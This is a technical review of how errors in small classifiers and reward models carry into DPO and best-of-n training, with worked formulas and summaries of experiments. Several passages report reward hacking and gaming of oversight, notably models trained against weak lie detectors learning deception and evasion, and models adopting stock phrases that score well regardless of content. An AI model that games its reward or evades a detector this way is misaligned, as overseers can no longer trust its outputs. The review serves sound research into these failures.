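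Training averages over many pairs, which affects the two kinds of error differently. If a feature has no effect on the score, the difference in that feature between the chosen and rejected answers varies randomly from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Over 10,000 pairs, the average difference shrinks to about 0.014, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn. The average difference in length stays at 1.0 regardless of the number of pairs. More data therefore reduces the effect of random error but strengthens what the policy learns about length. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, random label noise only increases the number of comparisons needed before their scaling law applies.

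The DPO loss shows the same contrast. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) applies the log-odds formula for the optimal gap in implicit reward to noisy labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers. With accurate labels, the optimal gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of the shorter answer. If 28% of the labels flip at random, the shorter answer wins 59% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.36, still in its favour. Now suppose instead that 40% of the labels that should favour the shorter answer flip, and no others do. The share of wrong labels is again 28%, but the shorter answer wins only 42% of the time. The gap becomes −0.32, and the policy learns to prefer the longer answer.

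A classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are not random like coin tosses. They average out only if the policy can't learn what causes them. For example, a small classifier might overrate answers that contain some odd combination of words. These errors would look random to a person, but a policy with many times more parameters than the classifier may still learn the pattern. Averaging also fails if the policy memorises individual pairs, because correct labels on other pairs then don't offset the wrong ones.

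The table also assumes that length and quality are unrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, a perfect ranker would choose answers 1.2 standard deviations longer at $n = 5$, and this classifier would choose answers 1.8 longer. Only the extra 0.6 comes from the classifier's bias. If the correlation were −0.5, a perfect ranker would choose answers 1.2 shorter, while the classifier's pairs would show no difference in length. The pairs would then look unbiased, but the policy would fail to learn that shorter answers are better. Measuring the bias therefore requires comparing the classifier's pairs with an accurate ranker's, which a trainer can only approximate by relabelling a sample.

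### From biased pairs to a biased policy

How much of the feature ends up in the trained model? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this for a policy that maximises a reward $r$ under a KL penalty. For any feature $g$, the change in its average level is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

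where the covariance and the expectation on the right are over answers from the reference model. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) For large $\beta$ the right-hand side is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$. A feature grows if it tends to occur in high-reward answers, and it grows faster as the penalty weakens.

For example, suppose 20% of the reference model's answers contain a stock phrase, and the phrase adds 0.5 to the reward but is otherwise unrelated to it. The share of answers with the phrase rises to 29% at $\beta = 1$, 40% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.1$. Without the bonus, the share would stay at 20% at any $\beta$, which is why Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create it.

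Best-of-$n$ sampling obeys a similar rule. The average of a feature $g$ changes by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As $n$ grows, $U^{n-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring answers. A feature that lowers the average reward can therefore become more common under strong selection if many of those answers have it. A test at small $n$ or large $\beta$ can give even the wrong direction for the change under stronger selection.

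The KL-penalised result carries over to DPO if the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the scores. Labels from a top-and-bottom ranking don't. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Their cleanest case takes the chosen answer from one batch of $n$ and the rejected answer from a separate batch. If no single answer is common and there are no ties, their result reduces to

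$$r(y) = (n-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score below $y$. In DPO the implicit reward takes the place of $r$, so the policy's log-ratio is this expression divided by $\beta$. Going from two samples to five has the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by four. At $\beta = 1$ and $n = 2$, an answer at the 90th percentile gains a factor of 9 over the median answer; at $n = 5$ it gains a factor of about 6,600.

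Real runs stop long before they reach that target. The usual procedure also takes both answers from the same batch, so the higher scorer wins every time the two appear together and the optimal gap is unbounded, as it is for any unanimous label. Pukdee and colleagues show that if something else limits the rewards, the solution approaches the separate-batch one exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They also find that a large $n$ has a drawback unrelated to error, because the pairs increasingly compare excellent answers with terrible ones and so provide little information about the differences among middling answers.

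The formula uses only the answer's place in the ranking, so it magnifies quality and error together, in whatever proportions the classifier's score contains them. This doesn't by itself explain why true quality would ever fall.

In the length example it wouldn't. Under a KL penalty, average quality rises by $1/\beta$ and average length by $0.5/\beta$, without limit. The policy becomes long-winded, but its answers keep improving on the measure called quality. For usefulness to fall, the extra length must do some harm. Suppose true usefulness is quality minus half the square of length, so that answers of average length are best. The average gain in usefulness is then

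$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{1}{8\beta^2}$$

The gain peaks at $\beta = 0.25$, where the average answer is two standard deviations longer than at the start, and disappears by $\beta = 0.125$. In terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is $1.26d - 0.2d^2$, which has the same shape as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling. A small constant bias and a feature that is harmless in moderation are therefore enough to produce the rise and fall, though the agreement proves nothing about their reward models.

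### A rare trait

A classifier can also fail because the trait it detects is rare. Suppose 5% of the model's answers show the trait, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 450 that have the trait and 475 that don't, so only 49% of the flagged answers are real examples, even though the classifier's overall accuracy is 95%.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) applies this arithmetic to best-of-$n$ selection with a yes-or-no classifier. If $p$ is the share of answers with the trait, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the share of real cases that the classifier misses, then

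$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)\,a}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of samples. With five answers per prompt, 38% of prompts yield at least one flagged answer, and with sixteen, 79% do. Sampling more answers therefore produces more pairs, but the chosen answer still has the trait only 49% of the time.

In most of the other pairs, neither answer has the trait. These labels aren't reversed, but the policy learns from them only what sets off false alarms. If the false alarms have no common cause, their effect mostly averages out. But if they all come from one stock phrase that occurs nowhere else, the phrase appears in under 5% of the model's answers and 51% of the chosen ones, while the trait appears in 5% of the model's answers and 49% of the chosen ones. Training on the pairs then promotes the phrase slightly more than the trait.

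The result depends heavily on how common the trait is. If half the answers had it, 95% of the flagged ones would really have it, and this is how accurate the classifier would appear on a balanced data set. Prompts that bring out the trait more often therefore help a great deal, as does a lower false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of flagged answers that really have the trait from 49% to 83%. Both calculations assume that the error rates stay the same from prompt to prompt, which is doubtful, since prompts that invite warmth probably also invite the phrases that a classifier mistakes for it.

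A classifier with graded scores can exceed the 49% ceiling if real examples score higher than false alarms. More samples then improve the chosen answers, whereas they make the answers worse if false alarms score higher.

### When the top scores are mostly error

With normal errors, quality always makes up the same share of a high score. That changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares the two cases. In both, quality is normally distributed and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

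| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed classifier is at least as good as the other. Beyond that, a higher score suggests a worse answer, because the score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens as the threshold for selecting answers rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers, so selection achieves nothing in the limit. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

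In this example, about one answer in 200 scores above 4, and about one in 900 scores above 6. A trainer who ranks five or sixteen samples per prompt will therefore seldom get one in the range where quality drops, while a trainer who ranks thousands would get one on most prompts.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error. A policy can give ordinary answers almost all the time and, very occasionally, one with an enormous error. In the example, giving an answer with an error above 100 once in every 100 replies raises the mean score by more than 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.1. Raising the mean of a normal error by 1 would require a KL divergence of 0.5. With rarer and larger errors, the policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean score at almost no KL divergence, with no improvement in true quality over the reference model.

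This second result matters less for ranking, because a preference pair doesn't record the size of the score. An answer with an error of 10,000 becomes the chosen one in its pair, just as it would with an error of 10. But ranking also removes one of the remedies, the bounded reward that Kwa and colleagues suggest. A classifier that outputs a probability already has a bounded reward, but squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change their order, so every pair stays the same.

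*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the classifier's effect on quality in best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the average true quality of the answers at each percentile of its scores. If quality rises all the way to the top percentile, more samples always help. If quality drops within the top 1%, more samples can lower the quality of the selected answers, because the share that comes from that region grows from 5% at $n = 5$ to 87% at $n = 200$.

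Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rankers have heavy-tailed errors. The scores of two open reward models, on random text and on a chat model's answers, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none large enough to matter. These tests measured scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. Over-optimisation still happens with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and quality are not independent.

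In one of their examples, a small dependence between error and quality is enough to undo the gains from ranking. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The classifier is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails. Yet as the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the answers above it falls back to zero, because only middling answers have errors large enough to reach the highest scores.

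*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same problem with answers that are either correct or incorrect. Even if scores in both groups are normally distributed, strong selection can favour incorrect answers when their scores vary more. Suppose half the answers are correct, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 0, 63% are correct. Above 2 the figure is 50%, above 3 it is 25%, and above 5 it is 0.5%. A trait classifier could easily behave like this, since there are many more ways for an answer to be bad than good.

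### A reward that mixes quality with something else

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, puts the dependence between quality and error into a single formula. The reward is a mixture

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable and $s$ is a spurious feature, one that the preference data reward but that has no value in use. A policy that maximises this reward under a KL penalty multiplies the frequency of answers with acceptability $q$ by a factor proportional to

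$$e^{\alpha q/\beta} \times \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta} \mid q\big]$$

The first part favours acceptable answers. The second part depends on how much of the spurious feature answers of quality $q$ contain. If the feature is independent of quality, the second part is the same for every $q$ and cancels out. The policy's answers then contain more of the feature, as in the length example, but acceptability still rises. If some poor answers contain a lot of the feature, the second part favours them, and it can outweigh the first if $\beta$ is small enough.

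In Gans's example $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Frequency in the reference model | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference model's average acceptability is 0.743. As $\beta$ decreases, acceptability first rises, to 0.82 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.85 at $\beta = 0.02$, then falls to 0.78 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.55 at $\beta = 0.005$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only the third answer, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

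Best-of-$n$ sampling follows the same pattern. With four samples, the best-scoring answer has an average acceptability of 0.84, because the choice is usually between the first two answers, which the classifier ranks correctly. With sixteen, the third answer appears in 28% of the batches and scores highest each time, and the average drops to 0.76. With nineteen or more, the selected answers are worse than random ones, and with 200 the average is 0.41. A validation test on the reference model's own answers would give little warning, since the correlation between reward and acceptability there is 0.88.

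## What do experiments with imperfect rankers show?

In theory, ranking more samples per prompt puts fewer preference pairs in the wrong order, but it can also teach the policy more of whatever the ranker wrongly rewards. Researchers can test this by varying the number of samples or the ranker. Several experiments have varied each, but hardly any have varied both, and nearly all used general-purpose reward models instead of small trait classifiers.

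### Ranking more samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the number of samples for four models. They used the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and versions of both that they fine-tuned themselves. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 answers to every prompt from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the answers, and each model then trained with DPO for one epoch on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The final test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a fixed competitor's. The test also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both sides' answers were equally long.

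The table shows that rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including an extra run with 400 samples.

| Answers ranked per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 5 improved the score greatly, but increasing it from 5 to 400 lowered the score by about 3 points. With 805 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so that drop alone could be due to chance. But the raw win rate fell further, from 47.9% to 42.0%, and the other models also failed to benefit. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining, the fine-tuned Mistral trended downward, and the fine-tuned Llama fluctuated without improving. Common practice stays well below the range where performance declines. For example, the procedure in the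 *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* ranks four samples per prompt.

Length doesn't explain the decline. The raw win rate held up worse than the length-controlled one, but it would have held up better if the policy had been learning to win with ever longer answers.

Xiao and colleagues then tested which answers make the best training pairs. From 200 samples per prompt they picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven answers allow 21 pairings in which the chosen answer has the higher score. Training all four models on each pairing gave 84 policies, and none did worse than the model it started from. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing took the chosen answer from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one from two below. Training on it gave a length-controlled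 win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples, and 5 points higher than pairing the best and worst of the same 200.

They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt, again for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Win rate, chosen = best of 400 | Win rate, chosen = 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
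| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 above | 28.4% | – |

In the table, when the best answer is the chosen one, any rejected answer between the mean and two standard deviations below it works about equally well, and only the extremes do badly. This supports a looser rule than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. Their rule's 3-point advantage over the usual one, which pairs the best and worst of five answers, is also uncertain. The earlier paper whose set-up they followed reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, so two implementations of the usual rule differ by as much as the new rule gains.

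### Ranker error or odd rejected answers?

Ranker error could plausibly explain the poor results at the bottom of the table, where both answers have high scores. If random error varies as much as true quality, the ranker misorders about a quarter of pairs in which one answer is taken from one standard deviation above the mean and the other from two. The answers in such pairs may also be very similar, which can make DPO lower the probability of both.

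By the same calculation, random error would put almost no best-and-worst pair in the wrong order, so it is an unlikely cause of the drop at the top of the table. A more plausible cause is that the worst of several hundred answers is often broken, for example because it repeats itself or switches language. Suppose one sample in a hundred is broken. With five samples per prompt, about 5% of prompts yield at least one broken answer, but with 200 samples 87% do. If the ranker correctly puts broken answers last, they then make up most of the rejected answers. The policy mainly learns to avoid a rare failure, and learns little about what separates a good answer from a mediocre one.

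The training loss fits this explanation. Xiao and colleagues compared loss curves for six data sets and found the lowest loss with the best-and-worst pairs. They attribute this to overfitting, and argue that the DPO loss saturates because the gap between the two scores grows with the number of samples. That argument is incomplete, since the ranker's scores don't appear in the DPO loss. Every pair starts with an implicit reward gap of zero, and the loss falls quickly only if the policy can easily distinguish the two answers. It can do so when one answer is broken, but it could also do so if the ranker consistently gave lower scores to answers with some harmless quirk, so a low loss doesn't rule out systematic error.

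In another experiment, they separated the effects of the chosen and rejected answers by fixing the rejected answer as the worst of five and taking the chosen answer from a growing pool of up to 200. This time, win rates rose with more samples for all four models, apart from a slight dip for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With Skywork, a different reward model, as the ranker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved and then levelled off. So the answers ArmoRM scored highest were still good at 200 samples, at least according to a GPT-4 judge, and the harm in the main experiment came from the rejected answers. ArmoRM may have given its lowest scores to acceptable but unusual answers, and a second judge would have to rescore the rejected answers to find out.

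A fixed $\beta$ may also have contributed to the decline. Under Pukdee and colleagues' formula, going from 5 samples to 200 has the same effect on DPO's target as dividing $\beta$ by about 50. Xiao and colleagues used one value per model whatever the number of samples, and for three of the four models it was already as low as 0.01. Some of the decline could therefore be ordinary over-optimisation, which a larger $\beta$ or a shorter run might have prevented. Over-optimisation can't explain all of it, because there was no such decline when only the chosen answer was selected more strongly.

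### The chosen answer matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of each answer in a pair separately. They gave each prompt five answers, written by people or by various models, and sorted them into tiers from best to worst by their Skywork scores, which they treated as the answers' true quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. The table gives the average of three runs on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

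| Chosen answer held at best | Win rate | Rejected answer held at worst | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over high | 33.6% | Low over worst | 25.8% |
| Best over medium | 34.2% | Medium over worst | 26.7% |
| Best over low | 34.5% | High over worst | 30.9% |
| Best over worst | 36.5% | Best over worst | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen answer raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by less than 3. In a further test, widening the score gap by swapping in worse rejected answers, with the chosen answers unchanged, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

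Best-and-worst pairs performed best in this experiment. This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, but the worst of five existing answers is a much less extreme choice than the worst of 200 samples. The two results are consistent if the quality of the rejected answer matters little until the answer becomes degenerate.

Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO aims for when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

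$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If an answer is almost never chosen, the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected is close to zero however often it is rejected, so making the rejected answers even worse changes little.

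This asymmetry suggests that a ranker does more damage by overrating a poor answer, which can then become the chosen one, than by underrating a good one. The effect may be weaker when a model ranks only its own samples, because it then has no better model to imitate. In this experiment, many of the chosen answers came from other models, so the policy could improve by imitation. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best answers alone, with no rejected answers, it reached 35.8%, against 37.6% for DPO with the same chosen answers and rejected ones sampled from the policy.

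*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to self-ranking. It replaces the chosen answers in an existing data set with the model's own top-scoring samples, and reports higher rewards after training and no sign of reward hacking. The higher rewards are weak evidence, however, if the ranker that selected the samples also scored the trained model.

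A rejected answer can also be informative because it is nearly right. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) used no ranker. They created each rejected answer by having the model insert a factual error, a logical flaw or an invented detail into a good one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.3 over seven measures before training, 65.7 after training on ordinary UltraFeedback answers, and 70.2 after training with the inserted errors. Rao and colleagues argue that moderately wrong answers are the most useful for training, which fits the results of Xiao and colleagues. But they trained with KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad, so their results are only weak evidence about DPO. The gains were also uneven, as Llama-3-8B became more truthful but its reasoning score fell from 68.5 to 62.9.

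### Small classifiers as rankers

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used small classifiers to rank a model's own answers by toxicity. They chose a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever wrote anything toxic. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. They then trained it using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, taking the least toxic reply to each comment as the chosen one and the most toxic as the rejected one.

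Wehner and Fritz compared three rankers. The first was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which reads the text of a reply. The second was a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model writes. The third averaged ten such probes. Each probe was trained on 500 replies labelled by the RoBERTa classifier, so the probes were imperfect copies of it. After training the model, Wehner and Fritz counted its toxic replies to 100 new prompts. They also checked whether probes could still recognise toxicity in the trained model, using AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

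| Ranker | Toxic replies after training | AUC of the ranking probes | AUC of probes not used for ranking | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All three rankers reduced toxicity from the starting rate of 23%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text stayed about the same with each. Ten probes did not reduce toxicity more than one probe did. The differences among the rankers are too small to interpret. With 100 prompts, the gap between 11% and 15% has a standard error of about 5 points, and each condition had only one run.

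The probes that did the ranking stayed accurate after this much training. Wehner and Fritz had expected training against a probe to reduce its accuracy more, and they suggest that DPO may preserve the internal features that the probe uses. Ranking with ten probes instead of one raised the AUC of the probes not used for ranking from 0.94 to 0.99. Wehner and Fritz still judge large sets of probes mostly unnecessary, because whoever trains the model can train new probes afterwards.

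The experiment could not measure how accurately RoBERTa itself classified the trained policy's replies, because its classifications determined which replies counted as toxic in all three conditions. RoBERTa was also used to train the probes and to rank the replies in one condition. If the policy had learned to write toxic replies that RoBERTa misses, the measured toxicity would still have fallen. Averaging the ten probes should cancel many of their individual mistakes, since the probes differed considerably from one another, but it can't remove mistakes that all ten learned from RoBERTa.

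Two studies used lie detectors, small classifiers trained to flag deceptive answers, to help label preference pairs. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that models trained with DPO deceived in under 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector accuracy, and that this rate rose gradually as the detector missed more lies. With online reinforcement learning, deception rates exceeded 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The DPO pairs came from a fixed data set written by other models, so the DPO result may not hold for a policy that trains on its own ranked samples.

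*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports odd habits in the trained models' writing. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". Many of these answers were truthful, so the model seems to have learned a style that earned high rewards whatever the content. The Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. All of these models were trained with online reinforcement learning, which gives a model more chances than DPO does to discover such a formula. Still, a warmth classifier might score a stock opening like "Unfortunately" as warmth.

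### Does a more accurate ranker produce a better model?

The best controlled comparison of rankers comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models ranked the same answers. The top answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine rankers. A separate copy of the model was then trained with DPO on each ranker's pairs, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The table also shows how often each ranker scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding.

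| Ranker | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *Starting model, without DPO* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
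| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The choice of ranker clearly mattered. The best of the nine raised the model's score by 38 points, enough to beat the starting model in about 55% of comparisons, while four brought no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so those four probably did little harm either. Larger rankers were not reliably better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter ranker beat its 20-billion-parameter one.

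Accuracy on correctness did not predict the outcome much better. The correlation between the two columns of the table is about 0.6, and it drops to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. A ranker's agreement with human preferences was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Its results in its weakest categories, such as coding or hard prompts, were a slightly better predictor still, perhaps because training exposes any area where the ranker is unreliable. With nine rankers, though, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before choosing the best.

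The same study offers some evidence on the effect of stronger selection. Each ranker picked the best of up to 32 answers, with no training involved, and the picks were checked against known solutions. On one coding benchmark, many rankers picked worse answers as the number of samples grew. Some were bad at judging code. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet it was among the better rankers for general conversations on Chatbot Arena, so a ranker's reliability depends heavily on the type of prompt.

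Mathematics offers a cleaner test because answers are either right or wrong. In *Libra* (2025), two models wrote four solutions to each problem, and seven rankers marked the solutions as correct or incorrect without seeing the true answer. Each training pair combined a solution marked correct with one marked incorrect. After DPO, scores on a mathematics competition rose with the ranker's accuracy, and the less accurate rankers brought limited gains. The most accurate ranker, which the researchers had trained themselves, judged 82% of solutions correctly on their benchmark. Training on its labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 competition, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.7% to 35.4%.

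These rankers accepted wrong solutions more often than they rejected right ones. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, accepted 33% of the wrong solutions and rejected only 9% of the right ones. Even the best ranker accepted 25% of the wrong ones. If chosen answers matter most, accepting wrong solutions is the more harmful mistake, because any of them can become a chosen answer. On the benchmark, where half the solutions were right, about 22% of the solutions the best ranker accepted were wrong, but its labels still improved both models.

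A ranker that is accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another, as happened with the empathy judges in *Echo-N1*. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares measures of reward-model accuracy with the results of online reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted those results much better than accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2, which correlated negatively with them. This finding may not hold for DPO.

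A small language model can be a useful ranker. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that a stronger model can learn better from a weak language model's preference labels than from human labels.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Comparisons of real rankers can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because rankers differ in which answers they misjudge as well as in how many. Researchers can control the number of errors exactly by starting with labels from a gold model and corrupting some of them.

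Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the effect of wrong preference labels on summarisation and dialogue. A small language model wrote eight answers per prompt, which were grouped at random into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters was the gold judge for both the labels and the final win rate against the starting model. The researchers then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong in three ways: flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely when two answers had similar scores, and adding a normally distributed error to each answer's score.

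Up to about 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more often than not, and training made the model worse only when the labels were purely random. This is because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 percentage points when 20% are wrong, and by 20 points when 40% are wrong. Across thousands of pairs, the labels as a whole still clearly favour the better outputs until that margin gets close to zero.

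Two later papers measured the same effect for ordinary DPO, and both found it mild.

| Source and data | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Anthropic dialogues | 84.5% | – | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same paper, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | – | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), planning tasks | – | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | – |

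Flipping 40% of the labels lowered scores by only about 5 points on each of the first two data sets, and those figures average ten runs each. The results in *ROPO* (2024) are less reassuring, with 20% noise reducing DPO's win rate by up to 14.4%. In that study, with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, DPO on Reddit summaries generally did worse after two or three epochs than after one, possibly because the policy had begun to memorise the wrong labels. The two papers in the table and *ROPO* all propose more robust losses, which creates an incentive to show that noise harms DPO.

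These noise rates are realistic. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published estimates of how often rankers disagree with a trusted judgement, which ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers and from 21% to 37% for reward models. A trainer who keeps only the top and bottom of several samples should get fewer wrong labels than these rates suggest. A classifier that makes many random mistakes can therefore still be a useful ranker if the training run is short.

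The results are much less informative about systematic mistakes. In all three kinds of noise that Gao, Alon and Metzler tried, the mistakes were unrelated to anything in the text, such as its length or a stock phrase. They found no significant difference between the three at the same noise rate and concluded that the rate of mistakes matters more than the type, but that conclusion holds only for the types they tested.

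### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied selection strength and ranker quality together, with a small classifier as one of the rankers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* gave nine rankers the same samples but always used 16 per prompt. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of samples but had no gold judge to check the ranking. Wehner and Fritz used small classifiers to rank five samples per prompt, but one of the rankers was also the final judge.

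The model in training would first generate a single pool of perhaps 200 answers to each prompt. A small trait classifier and a gold judge would each rank the same random subsets of 2, 5, 16, 64 and 200 answers. Human ratings of the whole pool would be too expensive, so the gold judge would have to be a large model, with people checking some of the chosen and rejected answers. Five subset sizes, two rankers and three random seeds make 30 training runs, far fewer than the 84 policies that Xiao and colleagues trained. A separate judge, not used for ranking, would then measure the trait and the general quality of the answers at several checkpoints.

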